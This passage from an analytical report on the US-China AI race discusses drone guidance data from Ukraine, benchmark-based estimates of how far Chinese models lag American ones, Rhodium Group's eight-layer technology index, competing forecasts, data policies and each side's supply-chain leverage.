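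It is also unclear how much of the data advantage would carry over to another war. Training data on vehicles in Ukrainian fields includes few ships, little open sea and no jungle. CSET's researchers doubted that commercial data would transfer well to military uses, and the same concern applies to data from a different battlefield. The robot studies are more encouraging, since models with broad earlier training needed only a little data from the new setting. A military could test this by training one model with Ukrainian footage and another without it, then comparing how many images from a new region each needs to reach the same accuracy there.

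### Drones, parts and guidance

An army can use a model trained on its data only if it has drones to run the model on. Ukraine's defense ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025, up from about 1.5 million in 2024. Vladimir Putin said Russia had produced more than 1.5 million drones of all types in 2024. These official figures cover different years and different kinds of drone, so they don't show who was ahead.

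Ukraine and Russia both depend on Chinese factories for many of their drones' motors, batteries and flight controllers, and for DJI's camera drones. Volodymyr Zelensky said in May 2025 that China had stopped selling DJI's Mavic drones to Ukraine while still selling them to Russia. Beijing denied favoring either side. China has little recent combat footage of its own, but it can slow drone production for an army that has a lot of it. Ukrainian companies have begun making more of their own parts, though usually at a higher price.

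Better guidance can make up for a large gap in production. On Bondar's estimates, a million drones with a 15 percent hit rate score as many hits as 200,000 with a 75 percent hit rate. Good training data could thus have the same effect as a fivefold increase in output. The gain lasts only until the other side has similar guidance, and Russia's crews record their attacks too. Once both armies hit their targets equally often, the one with more drones has the advantage again.

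## What does the gap between the United States and China show?

China is strong in almost everything that could produce an AI advantage, but it is short of advanced chips. It has 1.1 billion internet users, more electricity than its data centers can use, and about half of the world's phone exports. Its factories also make many of the parts in the drones both armies use in Ukraine. Yet Epoch AI finds that every model to lead its Capabilities Index since 2023 came from the United States, which suggests that behavioral data, power and device production do not decide who builds the best models.

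### How many months behind?

Researchers usually measure the gap by counting the months between when an American model first reaches a score and when a Chinese model matches it. On Epoch AI's index, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with lags ranging from four to 14 months.

A small error in a model's score can change the estimated lag by months. DeepSeek's V3.2, released on December 1, 2025, scored 144.6. OpenAI's o3 had beaten that score in April, seven and a half months earlier. But Epoch AI's confidence interval for V3.2 runs from about 141 to 147. OpenAI's o3-mini had reached the lower figure by the end of January, and xAI's Grok 4 passed the upper one in July. Those dates imply a lag of five to ten months.

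The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measures the lag with a method psychologists developed for exams. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is the function Meta used to train its reward model. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then scales ability so that 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten.

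On this scale, CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260, which means GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are about 14 times as high. DeepSeek V4 Pro would have about a 7 percent chance of solving a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time. CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about as capable as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. DeepSeek's own tests showed it level with models only two months old. The choice of tests explains most of the difference between the two assessments.

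| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics competition (OTIS-AIME) | 100% | 97% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 96% | 90% |
| Fixing faults in public software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 74% |
| Abstract puzzles, not public (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 46% |
| Rewriting programs in another language, not public (PortBench) | 78% | 44% |
| Difficult hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |

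A developer can train on problems like those in a public test, even by accident, but not on problems it has never seen. The mathematics tests are also too easy to separate strong models. CAISI isn't neutral, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which enforces the chip controls. However, it chose its tests before seeing the results, which makes it harder to pick tests that favor its side.

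The lag also depends on the skill. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that Zhipu's model, released in June, matched the overall performance of an American model released about six months earlier and the hacking ability of one released about four months earlier. Zhipu itself compared the model's coding ability with much newer versions of Claude.

Assessments of the gap disagreed most over Kimi K3. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that it had "all but erased" the American lead, citing a ranking for building web pages. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, but beat Claude Fable 5 on only 12. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government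 testers had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

Some analysts give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look much smaller. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of 6 percent for June, down from 9 percent in May. Caixin Global (2026) reports 2.7 percent from Stanford's AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives about 3 percent. A percentage means little without its scale. CAISI's 800 points are 37 percent below 1,260, but if CAISI added 1,000 points to every score, the same gap would be 20 percent.

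The most recent estimates are from November 2026. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese industry, puts the American lead at six to nine months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns of a Chinese lag of up to nine months as the United States tightens its rules on chips and distillation. All these figures compare released models, so they leave out any that laboratories in either country have not released.

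### What seven times the compute buys

Wang estimates that the United States has about seven times as much compute as China. If American compute triples every year, it was a seventh of its present size about 21 months ago (3^1.77 ≈ 7). If compute alone determined quality, Chinese models would trail American ones by nearly two years, but they trail by about a third of that.

The spending gap has grown without a matching change in how far Chinese models lag behind American ones. According to Goujon and colleagues, American companies spent five times as much as Chinese companies on data centers in 2022 and 2023, and ten times as much in 2025. Goujon and colleagues credit better algorithms, smuggled and rented chips, and distillation for keeping Chinese models close. One algorithmic improvement, a change to Kimi K3's design, reportedly made training about 25 percent more efficient for less than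 2 percent more compute. American companies also use part of their compute to serve a much larger paying market.

DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng argues that a shortage of compute also causes China to lose talent. A laboratory with few chips runs few experiments, so its researchers learn less, and the best of them leave for laboratories with more chips. If Liang is right, part of America's apparent advantage in talent comes from its advantage in chips.

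China's consumer data does little to explain how close its models are to American ones. In a mid-2026 ranking that Goujon and colleagues reproduce, the five best Chinese models came from Moonshot, Zhipu, Alibaba, MiniMax and DeepSeek. Of these companies, only Alibaba owns one of the country's dominant consumer platforms. ByteDance and Tencent, which own the biggest apps, don't appear, though the ranking covers only a selection of models. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) attributes China's strength to its dozens of capable labs, any of which may produce the next surprise.

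### Rhodium Group's eight layers

Goujon and colleagues think that comparing only chips and models makes the United States look stronger than it is. They divide the technology behind AI into eight layers and score each country from 0 (dependent on others) to 4 (dominant).

| Layer | United States | Its partners | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical raw materials | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Energy | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
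| Semiconductors | 0.7 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| AI models | 2.5 | 0.2 | 2.7 |
| Connectivity (mobile networks, undersea cables) | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Connected devices | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| Digital applications and services | 2.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Most scores are market shares multiplied by four. For instance, American and partner companies together supply 83 percent of the world's etching machines, so they score 3.3. Goujon and colleagues average the products' scores within each layer, and for a few layers they also count the size of the market or the quality of the technology.

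The near tie in AI models results from this averaging. Half the score is capability, and half is each country's share of downloads of open-weight models from Hugging Face. In 2025 Chinese models had 41 percent of those downloads and American ones 31 percent. Nobody can download GPT-6 or Claude, so the strongest American models add nothing to that half. If Goujon and colleagues converted downloads like other market shares, China's 41 percent gives it a download score of about 1.6 out of 4. Its capability score must then be about 3.8, so a lag of several months barely lowers it.

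Which country comes out ahead also depends on which layers are counted. Averaging all eight gives China 1.7 and the United States 1.3, while averaging only semiconductors, cloud infrastructure and models gives the United States 2.1 and China 1.4. The eight-layer average gives phone assembly the same weight as chipmaking and lets strength in one layer make up for weakness in another. But a data center with plenty of power and fiber still needs chips. Goujon and colleagues don't publish an overall average. They use the scores to show where each side is vulnerable, which is a better use of them.

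Combining American and partner scores also assumes that about 40 governments will act together. The United States averages about 2.2 with its partners, which puts it ahead of China, but it is behind China without them.

Goujon and colleagues don't give data its own layer in their index. They mention it under applications, where American platforms supply "valuable data feedback loops" for training, but they score sales there rather than data. The index therefore offers almost no evidence for or against the view that behavioral data will decide the contest.

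### Two forecasts

Li Cheng, a political scientist at the University of Hong Kong, expects China's strengths to prevail eventually. Chow (2026) reports that Li and two co-authors compared the countries on energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. They judged the United States ahead in chips and infrastructure and China ahead in energy and applications, and described the gap in models as narrowing to "a manageable range". They think China could dismantle American dominance within 10 to 20 years, largely because cheap open models spread quickly through its economy.

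Li's team and Rhodium Group disagree completely about applications, where Rhodium scores the United States at 2.9 and China at 0.8. This seems to be because Rhodium counts worldwide sales of business software, social media and AI products, while Li's team looks at how far companies inside China have built AI into their work.

Wang used to hold a view much like Li's. He thought China had only one serious constraint, compute, and that if it ever solved that, it would be ahead in power, number of researchers and industrial use of AI. China also had public support, with 84 percent of Chinese respondents in a Stanford survey saying they were optimistic about AI, more than double the American share.

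Over the past year Wang has come to favor the United States, mainly because the gap in compute keeps widening. Wang thinks Chinese chips need at least another decade to come close to the best American ones. Chinese laboratories also face a weak economy, pressure from Beijing to buy domestic chips, and the risk that the state will punish their founders as it punished Jack Ma, Alibaba's co-founder, in 2020. American laboratories earn far more and use the money to hire researchers, many of them Chinese.

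Both forecasts depend on when China can make enough good chips. Li's forecast of 10 to 20 years leaves time for that, while Wang doubts that China's other advantages will matter much before then. The lag in Chinese models fits Wang's account better so far, because China already had most of the advantages Li cites while it trailed.

### Does wide use matter more than the best model?

CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* names several Americans who think their country is pursuing the wrong goal in AI. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Selina Xu argue that American companies are distracted by artificial general intelligence while China concentrates on practical uses. Mike Froman, CFR's president, asks whether the United States is "racing toward the wrong finish line".

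Beijing's "AI+" plan aims for AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70 percent of the economy by 2027, although Goujon and colleagues call such targets vague and hard to measure. CSIS doubts that China is ahead, because surveys contradict one another.

| Survey | What it measured | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organizations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
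| McKinsey, March 2025 | Reported use of AI | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people who use AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |

Even the SAS survey found American organizations slightly ahead in fully implementing AI. By Microsoft's figures, Americans are much more likely to use AI, but China has more users, about 150 million compared with 58 million. The share of people who use AI matters more for productivity, while the total number of users matters more for collecting data. China's clearest lead is in factories, where it had about 2 million robots in operation in 2024, compared with 394,000 in the United States. Most of these robots follow fixed paths, so their number is weak evidence of AI use.

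National surveys also don't show which country's models people use. Airbnb runs customer service partly on Alibaba's Qwen, and this use counts as American adoption. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase nearly halved its AI spending through several measures, including making cheaper Chinese models the default for its engineers. China can therefore gain a good deal of influence abroad without leading in domestic adoption.

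Cheap models are enough for much everyday work, but not for everything. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, has argued that the strongest models matter a great deal in business, where more intelligence brings more profit, but less in consumer products. They also matter in cybersecurity. After Anthropic's Mythos model found unknown software flaws, Zhou Hongyi, who runs the Chinese security company 360, said China faced "one-way transparency", meaning that Americans could find the holes in Chinese systems before the Chinese could. In this field, even a four-month lag leaves a country exposed, however many of its factories use AI.

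### What governments do about data

Both governments treat data as a strategic asset, but in different ways. China tries to produce more of it. In October 2023 it opened the National Data Administration, which writes rules for trading data and pushes companies and government offices to share their data. Its head, Liu Liehong, said in August 2025 that China had built more than 35,000 high-quality datasets, totaling over 400 petabytes. Epoch AI's estimate of the world's usable public text would fill only 1.2 petabytes at about four bytes a token, so the Chinese total must be mostly images, video and other recordings.

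Chinese text is a particular concern because so much of the web is in English. CSIS notes that this could reduce the benefit of China's huge online population. Beijing is building national collections of Chinese-language text, along with technical standards for them. Chen (2026) reports in *Why data may become China’s most durable advantage in the AI race* that analysts call this a "more winnable" contest than chips, although they see problems with the quality and scarcity of the data. On July 5 the Communist Party newspaper Guangming Daily gave the subject a full page.

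The United States mostly tries to keep its data away from China. Since April 2025, a Justice Department rule has barred or restricted deals that would give China, Russia and four other countries bulk access to Americans' sensitive data. The rule has low thresholds, covering the genetic data of more than 100 people, the precise locations of more than 1,000 devices, or the health records of more than 10,000 people, even if the data is anonymized.

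TikTok was the most prominent case. In 2024 Congress ordered its Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the American business or lose access to the market. Under the settlement that closed in January 2026, Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and Abu Dhabi's MGX each hold 15 percent of a new American company, and ByteDance keeps 19.9 percent. Oracle guards the data, and the new company retrains the recommendation system on American users' behavior.

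No one has shown that any of these policies affected the quality of AI models. The American rule covers genomes, locations and medical records, which are useful for spying, blackmail and some medical models but add little to a language model. TikTok's viewing records, like Meta's, are valuable mainly for choosing videos. If they also helped ByteDance's chatbot models, those models should have fallen behind their Chinese rivals after January, but a change in ByteDance's supply of chips could produce the same result.

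China's text collections have the best chance of improving models, since Patel and Han found that better-chosen text brought large gains in small models. The benefit should appear first in tasks that depend on Chinese law, literature or local knowledge, which CAISI's tests hardly cover. A laboratory could measure this benefit by training two models with the same compute, one on the national collections and one on an equal amount of filtered web text. Until someone publishes such a comparison, the number of datasets measures only how much the government has collected. The leaders of Alibaba and Zhipu, like DeepSeek's, have said that compute is a key reason they lag.

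### What each side can withhold

The United States has influence over China's AI industry through chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory, while China's influence comes from materials. China is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals and has provided about 90 percent of the growth in the supply of cobalt, graphite and rare earths since 2020.

Rare earths matter mainly because they go into strong magnets, which turn the motors in cars, robots and chipmaking machines. Nearly all of these magnets contain small amounts of dysprosium or terbium, and China refines nearly all of both. In October 2025 Beijing announced that anyone trading a magnet across any border would need a Chinese license if Chinese dysprosium or terbium made up at least 0.1 percent of it. Beijing could not have checked every shipment, but it could have enforced the rule against particular companies. It postponed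 the rule for a year as part of a trade truce, and in August 2026 Goujon and colleagues still considered the rule a serious threat.

The small market for germanium can constrain the larger market for AI hardware. Manufacturers use germanium in the cores of optical fibers, and a rack of AI chips can need dozens of times as much fiber as an ordinary server rack. China produces about 79 percent of the world's germanium, and it restricted exports in 2023 in response to the American chip controls. Other countries can't easily mine more because germanium is a by-product of zinc production.

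Each side would need years to end its dependence on the other. Rare-earth mines outside China take about eight years to open on average, and Wang estimates that Chinese chips will need at least a decade. Until then, each side's ability to cut off supplies discourages the other from doing so. If Congress passes the MATCH Act's limits on servicing chipmaking tools, Beijing could withhold tungsten, molybdenum and magnets from foreign toolmakers. But shortages also give foreign buyers a reason to pay for new mines, just as the chip controls have given Chinese toolmakers new customers.

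China also has more to lose if the supply of ordinary chips breaks down. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States, probably because so much of its economy consists of making things with chips in them. The estimate relies on input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. Epoch AI used them to trace a chip shortage from the factories that lack chips to the industries that buy their products, both in a crisis over Taiwan and in a deliberate break in trade. China's strength in manufacturing therefore gives Beijing a reason to avoid a full break.
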